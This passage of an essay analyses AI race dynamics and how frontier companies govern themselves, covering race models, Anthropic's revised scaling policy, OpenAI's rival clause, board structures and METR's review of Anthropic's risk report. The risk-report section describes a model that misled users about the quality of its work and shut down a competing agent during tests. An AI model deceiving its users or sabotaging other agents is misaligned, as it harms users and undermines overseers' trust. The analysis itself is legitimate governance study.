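|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real value of µ or e, so these figures are useful for comparing cases, not for forecasting. At either level of enmity, and whatever the teams know, going from two teams to five nearly always makes the race more dangerous and never makes it safer. Halving the enmity makes the race safer in every case where there was any danger to begin with.

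More surprisingly, disaster becomes more likely when teams know their own or each other's capability. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to compensate by taking risks. When everyone's capability is public, the leader worries about the team just behind and sets its safety level to its lead divided by e, so it is careful only when its lead is large. If e is 1, a lead of 0.3 produces a safety level of 0.3 and therefore a 70% chance of disaster.

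Adding competitors can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A larger field then makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team with no need to cut corners. With µ at 10 and e at 1, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.5%.

In the model, when five teams race without knowing any team's capability, with µ at 2 and e at 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team insists on complete safety and the other four don't change, the chance of disaster falls only to 58%, because the careful team's chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%.

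Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out harm to outsiders. The teams care about disaster only as a loss to themselves, and the race is still dangerous. Including harm to outsiders would strengthen the case for restraint. The model also has one race and one winner, whereas real companies release one AI system after another and can do harm without being ahead. Its teams also can't talk, inspect one another or make agreements.

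Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information applies to capabilities, so it isn't an argument for keeping safety records secret. An inspector who reports that a company's containment works tells rivals little about how far ahead the company is. Secrecy also has harms that the model leaves out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

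It is also hard to decide how many teams to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 programmes working on general AI in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Far fewer can afford to train a frontier model, but more than two companies already can.

There is some evidence that people who are losing behave as the model predicts. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people choose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race, to test whether they responded to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the competition. Falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. The experiment can't reproduce the pressures a chief executive faces from investors, employees and the law, but it suggests that the company in second or third place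 deserves at least as much attention as the leader.

### Is the race a choice?

Bengio told the Security Council that the race "is not a law of nature" and that everyone loses it. He is right that payoffs don't force anyone to act. A company in the two-company example can accept 8 instead of 23. If it takes the 23, it is responsible for the added risk, even if pressure from competitors explains the decision.

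This doesn't make the model a bad guide to what companies will do, and Bengio himself warns against counting on them to slow down. His proposals would change the payoffs. One is compulsory liability insurance, which directly addresses the bankruptcy problem. If each company in the example had to insure half of outsiders' potential loss of 800, at a premium that reflected its conduct, its effective D would rise from 100 to 500, well above 287.5. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so insurance raises the limit without removing it.

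Bengio's claim that companies can slow down would gain support if several of them slowed down despite real losses, stayed slow while competitors caught up, and survived. OpenAI slowed its frontier development after the embarrassing failure in July, but it did so to repair its own safeguards. Anthropic withdrew an earlier pledge to pause, which is evidence that such restraint is hard to keep up.

In a 2023 essay for Time, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, questions whether AI development is an arms race. She argues that one side can get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but that with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but one person thinks that although sprinting may make them all fall in, Bob might sprint anyway and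 would be less careful.

Her argument fits the two-company example when D is large. When D is above 287.5, sprinting is a mistake even if Bob sprints. She also lists factors that simple models tend to fix in advance, such as how much going slowly improves safety, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when another party speeds up.

That last factor can change the kind of game the companies are playing. Suppose the chance of disaster when both companies rush is 14% instead of 18%, and D is 400.

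| One company's payoff | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 41 | −22 |
| It rushes | 32 | −13 |

Each company now does best by copying the other, so it will be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful and rush if it expects the rival to rush. When both are careful, neither has a reason to cheat, so promises and inspections could be enough to keep them careful. In the original game, each company would break its promise as soon as it could get away with it. Grace's advice to talk, make commitments and check that people keep them is therefore much more promising if companies believe a disaster would hurt them badly.

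It is hard to tell which game the real companies are in. Insiders who put the chance of extinction above 10% and keep working seem to be ignoring Grace's argument, unless they think a rival would cause the disaster anyway. Coxon gave roughly that account of his colleagues. Grace also points out that the payoffs differ between people. Most of the public hardly cares whether Meta beats Microsoft, while an investor or an ambitious researcher may care a great deal, though all of them face the same danger.

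Her view would look stronger if companies slowed down once they had good evidence that their rivals were doing the same. If they sped up despite that evidence, the original table would be the better description. Antitrust law limits what competitors can agree to, so a failure to coordinate wouldn't be enough on its own to decide between the two.

### Racing to the top

Amodei admits that commercial competition drives a "very real" race to the bottom, but thinks a company can use competition to push the other way, in what he calls a race to the top. A careful company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt, attracts talented people with its responsible practices so that others have to match those practices, and shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it works without anyone directing it.

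Sharing safety research can save many lives without helping to end the race. Suppose one company in the two-company example publishes a technique that halves every chance of disaster. If both companies still rush, the risk falls from 18% to 9%, which is a large benefit to everyone. But rushing is also more tempting because it is safer, and D must now exceed 662.5 before care is the better choice.

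Competition for staff and customers could remove a company's reason to rush. If the best engineers refuse to work for a company that rushes, it may no longer be able to take 80% of the market, and it has no reason to rush if it would take less than about 63%.

Amodei's main evidence is his observation of other companies, which he says almost always take an interest in a responsible practice once a few of Anthropic's recruits have cited it. He says he sometimes sees something similar with customers and the media.

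He is in a good position to see this, but he is describing the success of his own strategy, and he doesn't name the practices or count how many companies adopted them. Showing interest in a practice is easier than adopting it. A rival may also have acted because of a new law or an accident of its own. Dated records of which companies adopted which practices, and what they gave up to do so, would be much better evidence, especially if they included cases where nobody followed Anthropic's example.

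Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company, while it has more influence over the others, speeds up the whole field. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with µ at 2, e at 1 and nobody's capability known, four teams produce a 50% chance of disaster. If a fifth team joins and insists on complete safety while the other four carry on as before, the chance falls to about 48%. If the four instead cut their own safety, as they would in response to any new rival, it rises to about 58%. A careful newcomer can therefore make the race more dangerous unless it changes how the others respond, which Amodei says Anthropic can do.

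Embedded evaluators are an encouraging case, because within days Altman promised that OpenAI would accept them too. Zuckerberg made a similar argument when he said of Meta's independent evaluators that "other labs can just do this too". But a company can let evaluators in without slowing down much. Slowing down is harder to copy, because a company that does it alone may lose the staff and customers who make its example worth following.

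## Whether a company can bind itself

A company's promise to slow down matters most when it is expensive to keep, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to abandon it. This is the commitment problem. A company that can rewrite its own promise is bound by it only as long as it is convenient to keep.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test, and its newest model fails. In this invented example, holding the model back would cost $3 billion in lost sales, while breaking the promise would cost $1 billion in resignations and lost trust, so the company breaks it. If holding the model back had cost only $500 million, the company would have kept its promise. Someone who had watched it keep ten cheap promises would have learned little about whether it would keep an expensive one.

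A company usually loses less money by rewriting a promise than by breaking it. If it announces a looser policy months before the test, nobody can point to a dangerous model that it released in violation of its promise, and the damage might be only $200 million. The company would then keep the original promise only if the resulting delay cost less than that.

A company can make its promises more reliable by making them expensive to break, for example by signing a contract with heavy penalties. It can also hand the decision to people who lose nothing if the company has to wait. Ulysses did this when he had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens.

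### If-then promises

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards its models need at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first one for frontier AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research blog of GovAI, a centre that studies AI governance.

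The policy consisted of if-then promises. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would adopt a stricter set of safeguards. It called these sets AI Safety Levels. It described the second and third in detail and left the fourth and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

The promise to pause followed from this design, because Anthropic would have to wait if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

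Anthropic's pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund found that the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, of October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, though it would then have to press the US government to regulate. So the pledge already depended on rivals' actions well before Anthropic dropped it.

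In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards as a precaution, although it wasn't sure that its models had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to build better classifiers, programs that scan users' requests and a model's answers and block dangerous material. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the rewriting of the policy, thinks that without it Anthropic would not have become so good at stopping this kind of misuse, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities.

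This is good evidence that a promise can change what a company does even when the company is free to rewrite it. But Anthropic also describes the burden as reasonable, so the episode is weak evidence of how it would treat a promise if keeping it meant losing its place in the market.

### The pledge disappears

Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards and divided the remaining measures into those it plans to take whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model is in the second group.

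The new version also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with nonbinding public goals, and Risk Reports, which assess the danger from Anthropic's models every three to six months. The reports can cover models that Anthropic uses only internally.

Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite changed Anthropic's default from strong safeguards to weaker ones. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will add stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

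Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. If it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also gave other reasons. Its tests had given ambiguous results, and by the time a long laboratory study of biological risk was finished, more powerful models were available. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for a company to achieve alone, and RAND, a research organisation, had judged its own top security standard "currently not possible".

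Karnofsky's defence goes further, because he doesn't think unilateral pledges to pause were ever a good idea. He wishes the first policy had not given such a strong impression of being one. He argues that if admitting a model has crossed a threshold would halt the business, people inside the company will be under pressure to find that it hasn't. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable. He also expects a lone pause to make Anthropic look alarmist while helping its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause might be right in some circumstances, but doubts he could define them well enough in advance to promise one.

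Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the pressure he describes is easy to believe. It is at least as good a reason to let someone else decide when a model has crossed a threshold as to drop the consequences.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to agree with much of it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it kept its pledge to pause, it would either honour the pledge and fall behind, or use the exception and have a reason to play down the extra risk. They thought it better to drop the pledge openly.

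They are still seriously worried that other companies may copy the retreat without the Risk Reports, and that a report admitting to unacceptable risk will provoke less reaction than a broken pledge would have. Outside review is compulsory only in narrow conditions, and otherwise Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". They suggest some inexpensive promises it could have made instead, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level.

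The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he thinks that it broke them, that people had relied on them, and that breaking them makes it harder for anyone to trust the next agreement between AI companies or between companies and governments.

Anthropic can fairly answer that the exception was there for anyone to read, but it didn't use the exception. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still says that the situation Anthropic fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protection, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic rewrote the pledge before the exception applied, so its power to amend the policy mattered more than anything in the text. Williams and Freund also say that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic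 failed to correct them. So the charge that Anthropic broke its promise is mostly fair, even though it never released a model that violated the pledge.

### A threshold arrives

Anthropic kept revising the policy, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. According to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.1 made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. Every company already has that freedom, but this doesn't mean it will pause.

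One threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

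On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) explains that Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall pace. Zinner found no separate announcement. Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models were already past the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they weren't.

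The two lists in version 3.4 differ a great deal at this threshold:

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What it recommends that every frontier company show |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or misuse by a powerful state | Complete ambitious research projects on security | Even state-backed teams would not become much more able to cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Log all critical development work and have AI check the logs | Even a malicious employee with full access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |
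| The models' own behaviour | Test alignment systematically and publish findings | The models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |

Anthropic's own list consists of work to do, while the industry list consists of results to demonstrate. A company can finish all the work without achieving the results, and Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to stop training in the meantime.

The old policy would probably have required much stronger safeguards at about this point, although Anthropic had never fully defined them. People inside the company understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the business almost as severely. Anthropic therefore dropped its pledge less than nine months before it might have had to act on it.

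Anthropic's weaker commitments have had some effect. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October, almost three months early, the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for such flaws, and Anthropic itself judged that it had met this goal.

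Anthropic has also slowed down a little without having pledged to. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The delay helped it move staff to security work, and it fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, but Amodei recommends that the industry wait 60 to 90 days.

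Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the training begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. The post does accept that the schedule changed somehow, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share-sale filing. A false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, which makes a claim to investors more believable than the same claim in an essay.

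Amodei makes a larger promise in his November essay, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. Whether this promise takes effect depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI put its exception in plain view. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set itself four conditions:

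1. It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
2. It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
3. It must find that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It must still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

This clause is narrower in one way than the exception Anthropic wrote in 2024, because it applies only if a rival has released a system, not if the rival is merely close to building one. Two companies that both kept to such a clause would never trigger it unless a third company released a system.

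Once it does, the conditions give less protection than they seem to. If OpenAI has promised safeguards of 80 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a careless rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards of 30, the fourth condition would allow OpenAI to drop to 31. The third condition becomes easier to meet as the rival gets worse, because another source of a dangerous capability seems to matter less when that capability is already on the market. The least careful company could set the standard for everyone who copied the clause.

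The duty to acknowledge the change publicly is probably the most useful condition, since outsiders can check it and a government could act on the news. The other three conditions depend on OpenAI's own judgement. A group of its safety leaders makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

OpenAI can also change the framework regardless of what its rivals do. In the same update, it removed the risk of AI persuading and manipulating people from the framework, to deal with it through other policies. The four conditions on using the clause don't limit how OpenAI may rewrite the framework.

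### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The company's structure was designed to give the board this power. A nonprofit controlled the business, its directors chose their own successors, and investors such as Microsoft had no vote, so nobody could legally overrule the board.

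The staff still forced the directors to reverse their decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Many employees had been about to sell shares at a price the crisis put in doubt.

The episode was an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the directors complained about candour rather than a dangerous model, and they explained themselves badly. If they could have pointed to a documented danger, more of the staff might have supported them. But the episode showed that controlling the votes gives directors little power if the people who make the company valuable can leave together.

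OpenAI later proposed that the nonprofit give up control. It abandoned that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. In the restructuring that October, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. It received about 26% of the new company and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model.

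The attorneys general attached conditions to the deal, so officials outside OpenAI have some means of enforcing its commitments. Oversight inside the company looked weaker, since nearly the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company at first. And if the foundation ever blocked a valuable release, the staff could still leave, as they threatened to do in 2023.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

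Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who says Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors' duty to shareholders obliged them to accept it, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other factors. This legal form therefore protects directors who want to be careful, but it does much less to restrain those who don't, because under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how the directors strike the balance.

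The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to supply careful directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect their own successors. The trust elects four of the seven directors through a special class of share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), another special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses.

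The trust's majority on the board is one seat, so a single vacancy can remove it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported in early October that one of the trust's four seats was vacant and that the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had disagreed with the other three then, Amodei would have had the deciding vote.

The founders can also get rid of the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority of shareholders with voting rights. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that, in a fight over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules the same way. The need for unanimity gives the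 trust some protection, since a single founder could block its removal.

Employees might have strong feelings about such a fight. NPR estimates the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. OpenAI's staff had less money at stake and still forced the board to give way within a week. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, and many joined because of it, but a long delay that halved the share price would cost the average employee about $22 million.

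Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026 and released a safeguarded model of the same class in June. This delay is the trust's best-known achievement, but it did not test whether the trust could bind the company. Gadinis says that the trustees and the founders agreed about the delay, at a time when they felt Anthropic was ahead of its rivals. A real test would be a delay that the trustees wanted and the founders opposed while a competitor was overtaking Anthropic.

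The trust has gained some powers that don't depend on winning such a fight. Since version 3.2 of the scaling policy, in April 2026, it can ask for an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its influence should grow with time. According to Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?*, the founders' special share will disappear after most of them have left, while the trust will keep its own.

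### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Meta picked the first co-chairs, who helped it to choose the other early members, and it pays for the board through a separate trust. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, draw on their experience as members to set out what effective oversight of an AI company would require:

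1. The overseers must be independent and come from many parts of the world. They need power to make some decisions that bind the company, money it can't take back, and control over their own membership.
2. They must apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. The Oversight Board uses international human rights law, for example.
3. They must publish their decisions and reasoning, and the company must respond in public.

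Meta's Oversight Board has issued more than 200 decisions, and its rulings on whether a post stays up or comes down bind the company. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. But Meta still controls its general rules. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board could only complain afterwards that Meta had acted hastily.

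Meta's record of obeying two hundred rulings is better than what most companies' private promises can offer, because anyone can read the rulings. But restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while holding back a frontier model could cost billions. In that respect, the rulings are like the ten promises in the opening example that were easy to keep. Yoshino and Lemos acknowledge that moderating posts differs from governing AI, but they think the problem of restraining a powerful company is fundamentally the same.

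By their standards, Anthropic's trust is innovative but incomplete. Its governing agreement is secret, its trustees serve only one-year terms, and shareholders can override it through powers that few people understand. They want overseers of AI companies to serve fixed terms, be removable only for good cause, and publish reasoned decisions on specific questions. The scaling policy also falls short of their second requirement because Anthropic can rewrite it, as it did in February.

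Publishing the reasons would be the easiest of these changes. If the trustees had to say publicly whether they agreed with each major release, Anthropic could still go ahead against their advice, but its investors, staff and regulators would know that it had.

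## How well AI companies have kept their voluntary promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The promises were voluntary, so breaking one carried no legal penalty. Among other things, the companies agreed to have both their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to share what they learned about dangers, and to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model outside its developer's control.

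Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed the commitments. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting threats from insiders. A company scored one on an indicator if they found enough evidence, in what it had published about itself by the end of 2024, that it had done what it promised, and zero if they didn't.

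The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, equivalent to 25 of 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest with 13%, equivalent to four indicators, though it had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Each scored at least 60%. All six had also signed in the first round, which gave them longer to act and publish, so membership may not have caused their higher scores.

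### Failure or silence

A company may score zero because it broke its promise, or because it kept the promise without telling anyone. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have a good reason not to disclose how they guard their model weights, since the details could help a thief. Some signers, as Wang and colleagues point out, hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

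The scope of the promises makes a zero even harder to interpret. The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. A company that never trained such a model could keep its promises without doing anything. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than each company's own best model.

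The 17% therefore shows how little the public can find out about how companies guard their weights, but it is a poor measure of how well they guard them. Suppose one company spends $50 million a year on guarding its weights, and another leaves them on a server that every employee can access. If neither publishes anything about it, both score zero, and customers can't tell which is more careful. The careful company gets no credit for its spending, so it has less reason to continue.

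The scores may also overstate how well the companies did. Wang and colleagues relied on what companies wrote about themselves, so a score of one means only that a convincing document exists. They also couldn't tell how much of this work the companies would have done without the promises. They recommend that future signers publish a report after six months on what they did about each commitment. The White House didn't ask for such reports or create a way to monitor the companies.

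### The Seoul commitments and what the frameworks contain

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework, a commitment that is much easier to check. Four more companies signed later. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. Williams and Freund gave the same total in February 2026. As many as eight of the 20 signers had therefore not published a framework almost two years after the summit.

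Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

They also worked out what a company would score if, on every criterion, it copied whichever of the 12 did best:

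| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most of the companies could do much better by adopting practices that competitors have already shown to be possible. The gap between what they do and what they could do is widest in governance, perhaps because methods from other industries transfer most easily there. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and most of the frameworks don't mention an executive in charge of risk.

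Almost all the companies shared other weaknesses. Most had no process for discovering dangers that weren't already on their lists. None scored 25% or higher for defining how much risk it would accept, because they used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Their plans for preventing loss of control were mostly research they hoped to do. Several judged their own risk relative to their competitors', as OpenAI does in its clause about rivals.

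Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. They scored documents, so a company with a thin framework may still be careful in practice. But thin frameworks also make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its word. A company can't break a promise that it "may consider" pausing development, so it can build up a perfect record by promising very little.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

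Outsiders can learn more if a company shows them its internal documents. METR had this access for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, one of the regular reports that Anthropic introduced when it dropped its pledge to pause.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in a report on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 misled users about the quality of its work. When several agents had to compete for the same resources, it shut down one of its rivals.

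Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example because models may recognise tests more often than it believes, or because their abilities could change suddenly as they grow. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment.

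Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

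The doubt about methods is the most serious of these criticisms, because a test that nearly always gives the same result provides very little information. Suppose, using invented figures, that you think there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that Anthropic's method gives a "low" result 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. A "low" result would then reduce the chance that the risk is high only to about 16%. If the method gave that result just 10% of the time when the risk was high, a "low" result would reduce the chance to under 3%.

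Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR found another discrepancy in November, when it looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

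The public report was more reassuring than the private evidence on both subjects, so readers who had only the report would have underestimated both problems without being able to tell.

An earlier review suggests that METR can get a company to revise its work. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR then wrote an updated review to go with the changes it expected Anthropic to make.

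The October review was limited. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from the internal report, without the broader access METR had for its November assessment. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR changed only minor points in response to Anthropic's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting such an unflattering review appear, but the review was still a weak check because the company could have blocked it.

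METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its reviews, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Critics quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) doubt that it can act as a check on Anthropic while it depends on the company's cooperation. Anthropic has since promised six METR staff employee-like access, but Mother Jones notes that this still depends on company policy. An evaluator who expects to need a company's permission again has some reason to be lenient, even if nobody mentions it. METR's review shows little sign of leniency, but a less scrupulous evaluator could be easier to influence.

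### The chemical industry's promises

The American chemical industry tried self-regulation long before AI companies did. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies also suffered for others' failures.

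In October 1989 the chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme with six codes and more than 100 management practices. All members had to take part. The codes listed what companies had to work on but didn't set the results they had to achieve. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed itself once a year, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

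King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced pollution in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated each plant's expected pollution based on its size and branch of industry, so a plant expected to release 100 units that released 130 was doing worse than its peers.

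Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This result disappeared when King and Lenox looked at whether companies changed after joining or leaving, but so few did either during the period that this check relied on little data. They caution against concluding that the programme did harm, but are more confident that it didn't help members improve faster.

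The whole industry's toxic emissions still fell by nearly half over the period, and non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, possibly because the programme drew public attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

But if membership made companies look alike, it may have protected the worst of them, which King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". A company could join, benefit from the programme's reputation and do little of the work, as long as outsiders found it hard to judge its performance. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes the resulting problems in terms used in insurance economics: adverse selection, because bad companies have the most reason to join, and moral hazard, because members make less effort once they have joined.

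By 2002 the industry had made the programme stricter, replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that a federal government report credited the study with a direct role in improving the programme. So a weak voluntary scheme can get better, but this one had help from researchers who could measure its failure.

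### The nuclear operators' institute

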